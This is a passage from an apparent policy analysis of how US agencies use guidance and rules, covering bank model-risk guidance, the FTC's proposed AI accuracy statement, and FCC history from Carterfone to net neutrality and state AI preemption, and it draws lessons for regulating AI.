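Parrillo found that the pressure to follow guidance is often overwhelming but varies with the regulatory scheme. It is strong when a firm needs approval before it can act. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. FDA guidance describes a route that officials already accept, and arguing for another route risks a delay that may cost more than following the guidance.

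Continuing supervision creates similar pressure. A bank deals with the same regulator year after year on many matters that the law leaves to the regulator's judgment, so it has little reason to risk goodwill by resisting one guidance document. Closely supervised firms also employ compliance staff, who know the guidance well and tend to argue for following it.

When a firm doesn't need an agency's approval and isn't under continuing supervision, the main pressure to follow guidance comes from the prospect of an enforcement case. The firm weighs the chance that the agency will notice, the cost of a case whatever its outcome, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty. Parrillo's examples of weak pressure include OSHA's regulation of smaller firms and the FTC's consumer protection work.

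He also found that officials were sometimes inflexible, but seldom because they were trying to evade the APA. When a firm asks for an exception, its competitors may want everyone treated alike. Non-profit groups and members of Congress also press for consistency, and officials fear that one exception will bring many more requests. The agency also has to evaluate each exception, get a senior official to approve it and tell other firms about it. These are respectable reasons, but they don't help a firm that cannot get an exception.

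If Parrillo is right, the same AI safety guidance would have very different effects under different statutes. Developers who needed a licence to release a model would probably treat the guidance as law, while developers who only had to publish their own safety policies could ignore more of it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on a milder incentive, which is that signatories have a simpler way to show compliance.

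### Whether agencies use guidance to avoid rulemaking

Even if guidance has this much influence, agencies may not be choosing it to avoid notice and comment. Raso tested for that motive using data that a 2007 order from President George W. Bush required agencies to produce. He reasoned that agency heads who issued guidance strategically would do so at predictable times, depending on how long they had been in office, whether Congress and the president agreed with the agency, and how likely a court challenge was. He also asked whether agencies used guidance on a large scale compared with notice and comment, and whether they used it for important policy decisions.

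Raso answered no to all three questions. His evidence includes the low ratio of significant guidance to legislative rules mentioned earlier. He concluded that people who want to restrict guidance should first show that agencies commonly abuse it.

Raso's data depended on agencies to identify their own significant guidance, and a document that seems minor to the agency that issued it can matter a great deal to a bank or a drug company. Counting all guidance documents would not solve this problem, because the total mixes routine advice with major policy. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* gives such a count, reporting that federal guidance materials grew from more than 73,000 in fall 2020 to almost 110,000 in summer 2022. Raso's findings are compatible with Parrillo's, since an agency that is not trying to avoid rulemaking may still issue guidance that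 firms dare not ignore.

### Model risk guidance for banks

Bank supervision combines nearly all the pressures that Parrillo describes. Examiners visit regularly, the largest banks have them on site, and a bank needs its regulator's permission to merge or open a branch. This is why a 2011 document called SR 11-7, which had no force of law, became the standard reference for how American banks control their mathematical models. ("SR" stands for supervision and regulation.)

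Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value assets and to estimate losses in a recession. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote SR 11-7 to deal with the harm that follows when a model is wrong or when someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. They expected a bank to do three main things:

- Keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, with enough information to show the risks of each one and of all of them together.
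- Validate each model, normally before first use. Validators examine the theory and data behind it, monitor it as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened.
- Subject models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are independent of the developers, know enough to find the flaws, and have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

The last requirement is the most useful for AI. Many organisations can find someone to review a model, but the review achieves little if the reviewer reports to the person who wants to launch it.

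Examiners could ask for a bank's model inventory, select some models and read the validation reports. If the bank relied on a lending model that nobody independent had checked, examiners could raise a matter requiring attention. Such findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often examiners used SR 11-7 in this way or whether the banks' models improved. There is some evidence that banks read the guidance as stricter than it was. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

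### The leveraged lending guidance

In March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued guidance on leveraged lending, or loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. The agencies wrote that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) "raises concerns" in most industries, and bankers came to treat that ratio as a limit.

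Kim, Plosser and Santos (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the guidance reduced leveraged lending mainly at large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators issued clarifications. Lenders other than banks took over some of the business and borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund it. The stronger response at closely supervised banks fits Parrillo's account well. The shift to other lenders shows a weakness of regulating only the firms that an agency supervises, since some of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly.

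Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office whether the leveraged lending guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act defines a rule more broadly than the APA's notice-and-comment section does, so an agency can lawfully skip public comment on a policy statement and still have to send it to Congress. In October 2017 the office concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Act. Because the agencies had never submitted it, Congress could still have used its fast-track procedure to overturn the guidance more than four years after it appeared.

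Congress did not overturn the leveraged lending guidance, but in May 2018 it used this route to overturn a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans. An agency that does not submit its guidance therefore leaves it open to repeal by a later Congress.

After the 2017 opinion, regulators played the guidance down. Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, said in early 2018 that banks could make the loans they wanted as long as they stayed safe and sound. The OCC and the FDIC formally withdrew the guidance in December 2025, saying it had been too restrictive and had pushed lending outside the banks. The Federal Reserve did not join that announcement. For most of the time the guidance was in place, its status was uncertain, and a bank's lawyers could not have told from the text how much weight examiners would give it.

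### The 2021 rule on supervisory guidance

In September 2018 the main financial regulators said in a joint statement that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. Two banking associations pointed out that the statement was itself only guidance, and petitioned the agencies to put it into a binding rule. The agencies did so in 2021, after notice and comment.

Under the 2021 rule, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the agencies may not bring enforcement actions on that basis. Examiners may still mention guidance as an example of safe practice. The agencies also said they would limit their use of numerical thresholds, and that any they did use would be examples, not requirements. This directly addressed the complaint about leveraged lending.

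The rule gives banks only limited protection, because an examiner who cannot object that a bank departed from SR 11-7 can still object that its handling of models is an unsafe or unsound practice, and may have SR 11-7 in mind when deciding what is unsafe. In November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC's narrower definition of an unsafe or unsound practice took effect. At banks that these two agencies supervise, a weak validation process would now probably have to threaten material financial harm to meet that definition.

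### The 2026 revision and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and validation but mostly describes what sound banks do, whereas the 2011 version set out what banks should do.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
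| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Who validates | Generally people who did not build or use the model | Rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Repeat reviews | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce answers) from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered. Banks must use their general risk management to decide how to control the excluded systems. The OCC said the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. Nearly three months later, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described that request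 as planned.

The agencies could legally have revised SR 11-7 within weeks. They left the main text in place for fifteen years, and the FDIC took six years to adopt it. The revision came more than three years after the release of ChatGPT and left out generative AI, the technology that had changed most. The delay and the omission can reasonably be defended, because broad principles such as independent challenge age slowly and a premature standard for generative AI might have been worse than none. Still, being easy to change did not keep this guidance up to date. An agency also needs staff with the time and expertise to rewrite its guidance, and a reason to do so.

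Generative AI also makes it harder for banks to validate models from outside suppliers. This was already difficult because banks buy many models whose suppliers may not disclose the code or training data. For ordinary models, the agencies still describe validating the supplier's product as an important part of managing model risk. A bank that uses a frontier model over the internet usually knows even less about how the developer built it, so it is less able to challenge the developer's choices.

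### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC's proposal on AI is a harder test of guidance because the agency wants to influence state law as well as firms. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to limit state regulation of AI. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*, written for an association of privacy professionals, that presidents had historically avoided ordering the FTC to reach specific policy outcomes.

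The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its system toward another aim may therefore deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

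Errors caused by the technology's limits, such as invented facts, do not count by themselves. A company can also avoid liability by telling customers what its model aims to do, but the disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what they expect. A line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

The FTC added that complying with a state law is no defence. Its main example was Colorado, which had passed a broad AI discrimination law in 2024 and revised it in May 2026. The FTC argued that a developer that could be liable for discrimination by its customers might alter its model's outputs to protect itself. The FTC (2026) considers such a state law "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it, to the extent that the two conflict.

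#### The main objections

The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Congress designed the FTC Act to let states have their own consumer protection laws, and that a policy statement cannot create a power to override them. The FTC can override conflicting state laws through a formal rule, as it did in the 1980s with a rule on debt collection, but he estimates that such a rule takes about seven years. Even if a state required misleading outputs, a developer could probably obey both laws by disclosing this to users. Arnold & Porter suggests that state laws might still obstruct the federal purpose by pushing developers toward changes that are hard to disclose. A court might accept this argument about a particular law, but the FTC would need evidence that the law had that effect.

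ACLU (2026), a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that choices about a model's output are editorial decisions, which the First Amendment protects. It adds that discrimination in hiring or lending is conduct, not speech, so states can regulate it without forcing anyone to say something false. The FTC would probably reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims. That reply works for a company that advertises its model as neutral, but less well for one that has made no such claim, because the FTC would then have to decide what neutrality means.

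The ACLU also says that the FTC offers no evidence that reasonable customers expect an AI system to disregard discrimination law. A survey could easily test what customers expect, which makes the lack of evidence harder to excuse. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC was wrong to treat attempts to remove bias as making systems less accurate.

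Opposition also came from groups that usually want less regulation. In *Public Comment re*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) say that replacing many regulators with one does not help if the result still burdens innovation and expression. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the FTC does not clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". A vague mandate is easier to defend if the agency's explanation makes it more specific, but the FTC's explanation uses words at least as vague as "deceptive".

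#### Comment period and present status

The FTC accepted comments until 31 July, 30 days after it announced the proposal and 24 days after the text appeared in the *Federal Register*. It was not required to ask for comments. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) says that the FTC had not put earlier policy statements out for comment, and suggests that it may have done so this time because it had lost staff with AI expertise. The commission, which has five seats, approved the request for comment by two votes to none.

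By early December 2026 the FTC had not published a final version. Colorado's attorney general did not wait for it, and in October issued draft rules that would take effect on 1 January 2027.

Even a final statement might have little direct effect. It would create no new obligation, so a court would probably treat it as a genuine policy statement, which a developer or a state would find hard to challenge before the FTC used it. AI developers do not need the FTC's approval and have no resident examiners. A first violation of the ban on deception usually brings no fine, and since the *Intuit* decision the FTC has found it harder to use its internal process against advertising claims. But an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, so many developers might add a disclosure, which is cheap. That would change the models less than the FTC seems to want.

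### Speed and accountability

An agency can usually issue guidance much faster than a major rule. The FTC published its proposed statement less than seven months after President Trump ordered it, and could lawfully have made the statement final that day. But the public has no right to comment on guidance, and the courts have little opportunity to review it.

Non-binding guidance can also hurt firms, because an agency can go back on a promise of leniency. Colorado's attorney general told businesses that enforcement of the new AI rules would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the statement gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against" and asked for the policy to go into the rules themselves. The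 people a law protects are in a worse position, because if an agency announces that it will not enforce part of a statute, they may have had no chance to comment and usually have no standing to sue.

Some safeguards would take an AI regulator almost no time. Publication would take the least, and it is the one missing from the federal framework for reviewing frontier models. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to put their guidance in searchable databases and to let the public petition for changes. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* criticises that decision, arguing that agencies can use guidance to bind people without notice. Even if Raso is right to doubt that agencies do this often, there is still a case for making sure firms can find the documents.

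Public comment takes about a month, and an agency that needs to act quickly can take comments after the guidance takes effect. The FDA has worked this way since 2000. Its regulations normally require it to seek comments on a draft of important guidance, but it can issue the document immediately when prior comment is not feasible and revise it later. The main danger is that an agency never finalizes its guidance. Some FDA drafts have stayed drafts for years, and companies follow them anyway.

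The FDA's regulations also let a company use a different approach from the one in the guidance, as long as it satisfies the statute and the rules. This right would be especially valuable for AI, since a developer may find a better safety test than the ones officials knew about when they wrote the guidance. The right causes no delay at the start, but Parrillo's interviews suggest that honouring it takes a lot of agency resources. Someone with enough expertise has to judge whether the alternative is as good, and someone senior has to approve it. The agency should then publish its reasons so that other developers can use the same alternative. A small AI agency might have only a few people who could do this work, and it would need the same people to test new models.

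## The FCC: rules that lasted and rules that were reversed

Agencies often let guidance go out of date, even though it is easy to revise. The FCC's binding rules are harder to revise, yet the agency reversed some of them every few years, while others lasted for decades with little change. Throughout, Congress told the FCC to act as the "public interest" requires. After a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Doris Matsui asked the agency's chair, Brendan Carr, to explain that phrase. In *Responses to Questions for the Record*, Carr (2026) replied that precedent and court decisions had defined it over many years. Vague mandates usually get their meaning this way, but his answer does not explain why some of the FCC's decisions lasted and others did not.

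### Carterfone and the telephone jack

In the 1950s AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and did not let customers attach equipment it had not supplied. It even objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overruled it in 1956, reasoning that customers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them and do not harm the public.

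Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio, so that people on ranches and in oil fields could take calls. The user rested the handset in a cradle, and the device did not touch the telephone wires. AT&T said its rules forbade the device. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC found that the device did not materially harm the network and struck down AT&T's ban, but it still allowed telephone companies to propose restrictions to prevent real harm.

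AT&T used that opening to require customers, from 1969, to connect their own equipment through a protective unit rented from the telephone company. The FCC replaced this system in 1975 with its own rules, known as Part 68, but court challenges delayed them until 1977. Customers therefore waited nine years after *Carterfone*, and more than twenty after the Hush-A-Phone ruling, before they could easily connect their own equipment.

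The FCC's Part 68 rules continued to work well as new devices appeared. They defined harm as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the telephone company's equipment, faults in its billing equipment, or worse service for people other than the device's user. A manufacturer tested its device against electrical limits and registered it with the FCC, and the customer plugged it into a standard jack. Companies sold answering machines, fax machines and modems this way, and the FCC did not need to know what a device was for or decide whether the public needed it.

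The principle behind Part 68 lasted longer than its numerical limits. By the late 1990s manufacturers had designed modems to receive 56 kilobits a second, but the limit on signal power held them to about 53. The FCC proposed relaxing the limit in 1998. Two years later it handed the job of writing most of the technical criteria to a private body, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments. The FCC kept the definition of harm and the power to hear appeals.

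The same approach failed for cable television, where the network's owner could keep changing the interface. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to create a retail market for cable boxes, which most customers rented from their cable company. The FCC made cable companies support a removable security card that would work in anyone's box. By the mid-2010s, boxes bought at retail used about 600,000 of these cards, while cable companies had put more than 50 million into boxes they rented out. Telephone lines had worked much the same way for decades, but cable companies kept adding features that the card did not support, and they had little reason to make a rival's box work well.

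### Unlicensed radio

A radio transmitter normally needs an FCC licence. Part 15 of the FCC's rules exempts low-power devices on condition that they cause no harmful interference to licensed users and accept any interference they receive. In 1985 the FCC extended this exemption to much stronger transmitters, of up to one watt, in three bands where interference from microwave ovens and industrial equipment already made licensed services unattractive.

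The FCC's 1985 decision regulated power and interference and left the use, the manufacturer and the communication protocol open. The FCC did not have Wi-Fi in mind. NCR, a maker of cash registers, saw a chance to connect its machines without cables, and its engineers helped start the work on a common standard, which appeared in 1997.

The FCC made one exception, which caused trouble later. The 1985 rule required the stronger devices to use "spread spectrum", a technique that spreads a signal over a wide range of frequencies so that it disturbs other users less. The requirement was a reasonable proxy for low interference at the time, but by the end of the 1990s engineers had a faster method that did not fit the definition. The FCC dropped the requirement in 2002, and a much faster version of Wi-Fi in the same band followed in 2003.

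The FCC is still adding to Part 15. Carr's answers describe a new class of unlicensed device that the FCC unanimously approved in January 2026. These devices can operate outdoors at higher power in the 6 GHz band, but must stay off certain frequencies in particular zones to protect licensed users. Narrower parts of the rules need more attention. In December 2025, car makers and wireless companies asked the FCC to update its limits on ultra-wideband devices, which include car key fobs and luggage trackers. The FCC's engineers sought comments four days later, and Law360's *FCC Looks At Modernizing Rules For Ultra-Wideband Devices* reports that the agency could soon revise these "decades-old" rules.

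A weakness of Part 15 is that unlicensed users have no right to protection from interference. The FCC has been considering a proposal from NextNav to run a high-power positioning service in a band full of unlicensed devices used in logistics, shops and security. Carr told Congress that the agency had made no decision. If it approves the service, the owners of those devices will have to rely on whatever conditions the FCC attaches.

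### Basic and enhanced services

In the 1960s, telephone companies could have used their control of the lines to dominate the new business of remote computing. The FCC began an inquiry in 1966 and decided in 1971 to regulate "communications" but not "data processing". It classified services that mixed the two case by case. Computers soon became part of nearly every communications service, and the FCC had to begin a new inquiry in 1976.

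Its second attempt, the *Computer II* decision of 1980, classified services by what they did with the customer's information. A "basic" service carried information from one place to another without changing it. An "enhanced" service did anything more, such as processing the information or letting the customer use stored data. Telephone companies had to sell basic service to everyone on equal terms, including their competitors in enhanced services. The FCC left enhanced services almost entirely unregulated.

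The commercial internet developed on the enhanced side of this distinction. Thousands of internet providers reached their customers over telephone lines without a licence, and a separate FCC exemption spared them the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. Congress adopted a close equivalent of the distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines a "telecommunications service" and an "information service".

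The safeguards around the line were less stable. The FCC had required AT&T to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary. In 1986 it replaced that requirement with rules on equal access, and a federal appeals court rejected the agency's reasoning in 1990 and again, in part, in 1994. The line failed when cable companies began to sell internet access over networks they had never been required to open to competitors. They sold transmission and processing as a single product, so the FCC had to decide whether the customer was buying one service or two.

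### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging for priority. The FCC can fully impose this only on telecommunications services, because the Communications Act forbids it to treat information services as common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms. The dispute was therefore about which of the two definitions fits internet access. Telecommunications is the transmission of information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", while an information service offers a capability for storing, processing or retrieving information.

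Home internet access can reasonably fit either definition. The provider carries data unchanged between a customer and a website, but it also runs systems that look up addresses and store copies of popular pages. The FCC called it an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice six to three in *NCTA v. Brand X* (2005). The majority thought the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency under *Chevron*. It added that an agency could change its reading if it explained why, and the FCC has since done so three times.

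| FCC decision | Classification of broadband | Time from notice to decision | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable ruling, 2002 | Information service | 18 months | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| Open Internet Order, 2015 | Telecommunications service | 9 months | Appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| Repeal, 2017 | Information service | 7 months | Appeals court upheld most of it in 2019 |
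| Restoration, 2024 | Telecommunications service | 6 months | Appeals court struck it down in January 2025 |

The FCC had first tried to protect net neutrality without reclassifying broadband. In 2008 it ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing traffic, and in 2010 it wrote general rules. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the order in 2010 and most of the rules in 2014, so the FCC reclassified broadband in 2015.

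Each reversal required a new round of notice and comment, even though the commissioners' votes were predictable. The last three decisions passed three to two on party lines. These rulemakings were much faster than the ossification thesis would predict for such an important subject, probably because each new majority had already made up its mind and could reuse old arguments and evidence. Vacancies delayed the FCC more than procedure did. After President Biden took office in 2021, the commission remained split two to two until September 2023, so it could not even propose restoring the rules.

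The FCC's speed did not help it keep up with technology. It classified home internet access as telecommunications in 2015, reversed that in 2017 and restored it in 2024, following elections rather than changes in the service. The prohibitions on blocking and slowing traffic hardly changed between 2010 and 2024, so the fight was mostly about the FCC's authority and what else it might use it to do, such as regulate prices.

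In January 2025, after *Loper Bright* had ended judicial deference to agencies, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that broadband providers offer only an information service and that the FCC could not choose otherwise. The ruling probably ends the cycle unless Congress changes the statute or another court disagrees. It also fixes the classification, so a future FCC with good evidence of harm could not respond as it did in 2015. States have filled some of the gap. California's 2018 net neutrality law survived a challenge in a federal appeals court in 2022.

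### Forbearance and biennial review

Congress expected the 1996 Act to go out of date and gave the FCC two ways to cut it back. One is forbearance, which lets the FCC stop applying parts of the statute itself, a power few agencies have. The FCC must forbear if a requirement is no longer needed to keep prices and practices fair or to protect consumers, and if forbearing would serve the public interest. A telecommunications carrier can petition for forbearance, and the petition succeeds automatically if the FCC does not deny it within a year, or 15 months with an extension.

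The automatic deadline gave the FCC a strong reason to act, but it also allowed a petition to succeed without a decision. In March 2006 the commissioners split two to two on Verizon's petition about its broadband services for businesses. Verizon won because the FCC had not denied the petition by the deadline, and competitors lost their protection without any official explaining why. The appeals court in Washington later held that there was no agency decision for it to review.

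Forbearance worked better as a way to tailor regulation. When the FCC reclassified broadband in 2015, it set aside 30 provisions of the statute and more than 700 regulations that would otherwise have applied, many of them written for telephone monopolies. But the FCC can use forbearance only to remove obligations, not to replace them with better ones, and only for telecommunications carriers and services.

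Biennial review requires the FCC to examine its telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year and to repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. The 2000 review led to the transfer of Part 68's technical criteria, probably the best result of any biennial review. In 2004 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC could keep a rule that was useful but not indispensable, so the review put little pressure on the agency. A similar duty to review limits on media ownership, which Congress changed from every two years to every four, has worked less well. The FCC finished its 2018 review in December 2023, after broadcasters had gone to court to force a decision.

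A recent clean-up suggests how much the biennial reviews missed. In March 2025 the FCC opened its "Delete, Delete, Delete" proceeding. A year later, Carr (2026) reported in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that the first phase had removed about 1,274 rule provisions and nearly 150,000 words, partly through seven direct final rules. By then the 1996 Act had called for fourteen biennial reviews. The number of deleted words does not show that the remaining rules are better, and many of the deleted rules no longer affected anyone. Still, a duty to review with no penalty for doing it badly was evidently not enough to remove even those rules.

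### The FCC and state AI laws

The distinction between telecommunications and information services now limits what the FCC can do about AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to consider whether state AI laws interfere with its work. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* reports that Carr cited two provisions of the Communications Act that September. The main one, section 253, lets the FCC override state and local requirements that prevent a company from providing a telecommunications service. The FCC has usually used it against slow permits and high fees for laying cable.

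Later that month, in a long notice of inquiry on obstacles to building wired networks, the FCC asked whether state or local limits on AI "are prohibiting or effectively prohibiting" wireline telecommunications services. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation in inquiry* gives the comment period as 17 November to 17 December. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected to a similar idea in a separate proceeding on wireless networks. The wireless proceeding carries more risk for the states because it is a proposed rulemaking, so the FCC could go straight from it to a final rule.

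In December 2025, the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, objected to the FCC's inquiry into preempting state AI laws. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), they argued that the notice was too vague under the APA to support any action, and that AI is an information service outside the FCC's jurisdiction. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports their reasoning that telecommunications means sending information unchanged, whereas AI transforms and generates it.

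The attorneys general also questioned whether state AI laws had any connection with networks. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* lists the kinds of law they had in mind, including those on explicit deepfakes, using AI to set rents, and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. It is hard to see how any of these could stop a company from running a telephone network.

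Supporters of the inquiry made a narrower case. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that INCOMPAS, a telecommunications trade association, wanted the FCC to look at state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit automation. If a state barred carriers from using AI to route traffic, section 253 might well apply. But that argument would not apply to state laws on frontier models, because they impose duties on developers, not carriers.

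The FCC's own history weakens the broader claim. When the FCC repealed net neutrality in 2017, it also tried to stop states from adopting their own versions. Carr voted for the repeal and against the 2024 restoration. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington rejected the part of the order that blocked state rules, because the FCC had given up its authority to regulate broadband as a carrier service and so could not use that authority to override the states. The same objection applies with more force to AI, which the FCC has never regulated. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, quoted in Route Fifty, points out that AI services run over broadband, which is itself an information service, so they are a step further removed from telecommunications.

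### The proposed disclosure standard

Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to write its statement on AI accuracy, also tells the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Section 6, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). The deadline is 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a Senate hearing six days after the president signed the order, Carr promised to open the proceeding and said he was "open-minded" about the result, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called the FCC's authority "very dubious".

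The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026. Axios reported in April that the department had missed the date (*Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026), and in June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) said the delay had left the FCC "in limbo". On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year's federal attempts to override state AI laws (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The review names the executive order, a White House legislative framework and the FTC's proposed statement as the main attempts, and mentions no FCC proceeding.

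If the FCC does open a proceeding, it will have to find a statute that supports a standard. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, knows of no FCC power comparable to the one the Biden administration used under the Defense Production Act. He also quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of overriding state AI laws, who studied the Communications Act and called the effort "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Such doubts from a supporter of the policy suggest that the FCC's chances in court are poor.

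The FCC could still publish a voluntary disclosure format, which some developers might adopt. The format would probably not override state laws, since they do not conflict with a federal standard that nobody has to follow.

### When a broad rule lasts

Part 68 and Part 15 lasted because the FCC regulated a harm that a laboratory could measure at the point where a device met a shared system. An engineer can connect a telephone to test equipment and read the voltage, or measure how strongly a transmitter disturbs a neighbouring frequency, without knowing what either device is for. *Computer II* also depended on a point of connection, but its test was a legal one and harder to apply. It required telephone companies to offer transmission on equal terms, whatever a customer planned to do with it.

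The FCC's rules became outdated first where they named a technique, a number or a category of technology, as with the spread spectrum requirement, the signal limit on modems and the 1971 distinction between communications and data processing. This would have mattered less if the FCC could have changed these details without reopening the principles behind them, as it eventually arranged for Part 68.

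This explanation does not easily account for net neutrality. The net neutrality rules also governed a point of connection, and customers and websites can often detect blocking. The rules failed because the FCC's authority depended on a classification that each new majority could reverse, and because broadband providers had the money and motive to keep fighting. AT&T had fought *Carterfone* too, but the FCC's power over telephone companies' terms of service was not in doubt, and once Part 68 took effect, a growing industry of equipment makers was there to defend it. AT&T's break-up in 1984 also removed the strongest opponent of open connection, so antitrust law is part of the reason the connection rules lasted.

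### The test for general-purpose AI

Secure authority is the easiest of these conditions to meet for AI, because Congress can supply it. Measurable harm is much harder, because the same text, image or action from a model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. No measurement of a model corresponds to the voltage on a telephone line. At a Washington conference on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that lawmakers still had to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His members have an interest in delay, but he is right. The FCC had decided what to measure on telephones, and against which standards, before it asked manufacturers to test anything.

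The systems that Part 68 protected also changed slowly. A telephone from the 1950s would still work on a line in the 1990s. The FCC was able to take nine years to turn *Carterfone* into workable rules because the telephone network barely changed in that time. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the same panel, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposed three-year limit on new state rules.

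Some narrower harms from AI occur at a specific point that a regulator can identify, such as a telephone call. A 1991 statute restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the statute. The FCC could apply the statute to AI so quickly because Congress had restricted a kind of call without naming a technology.

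The protection against calls with artificial voices is less secure than its wording suggests. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 statute. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC took comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial voices. The group argued that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech. An agency that can waive a good rule can also weaken it shortly before an election.

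Lawmakers could look for similar points of contact for frontier models, such as the theft of a model's weights, a developer's report after a serious incident, or a model's access to particular tools and networks. Rules on these would not cover much of the risk, but they would not depend on predicting how models will work. Computation thresholds are more like the spread spectrum requirement, so a statute that relies on them should specify who can replace them and how soon.

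## Rules written or checked by private bodies

When a computation threshold stops working, an agency may not employ anyone who can replace it. The FCC dealt with a similar problem by letting a private council write most of the technical criteria for telephones. American regulators share work with private organisations in at least four ways, and proposals for AI "self-regulation" often mix them up.

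| Arrangement | What the private party does | Who pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Writes rules for its industry and disciplines members | Its members | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) |
| Internal model | Measures the firm's own risk, using a method its regulator has approved | The firm itself | Capital requirements for large banks |
| Paid assessor | Judges another firm for investors or regulators | Usually the firm it judges | Credit rating agencies |
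| Standard adopted by reference | Writes a technical standard that a government then makes binding | Its members and buyers of the standard | National Electrical Code |

### Technical standards that governments adopt

In 1995 Congress told federal agencies to use private technical standards where practical instead of writing their own. This saves the agencies work, but it gives whoever votes in the private bodies that write the standards influence over the law.

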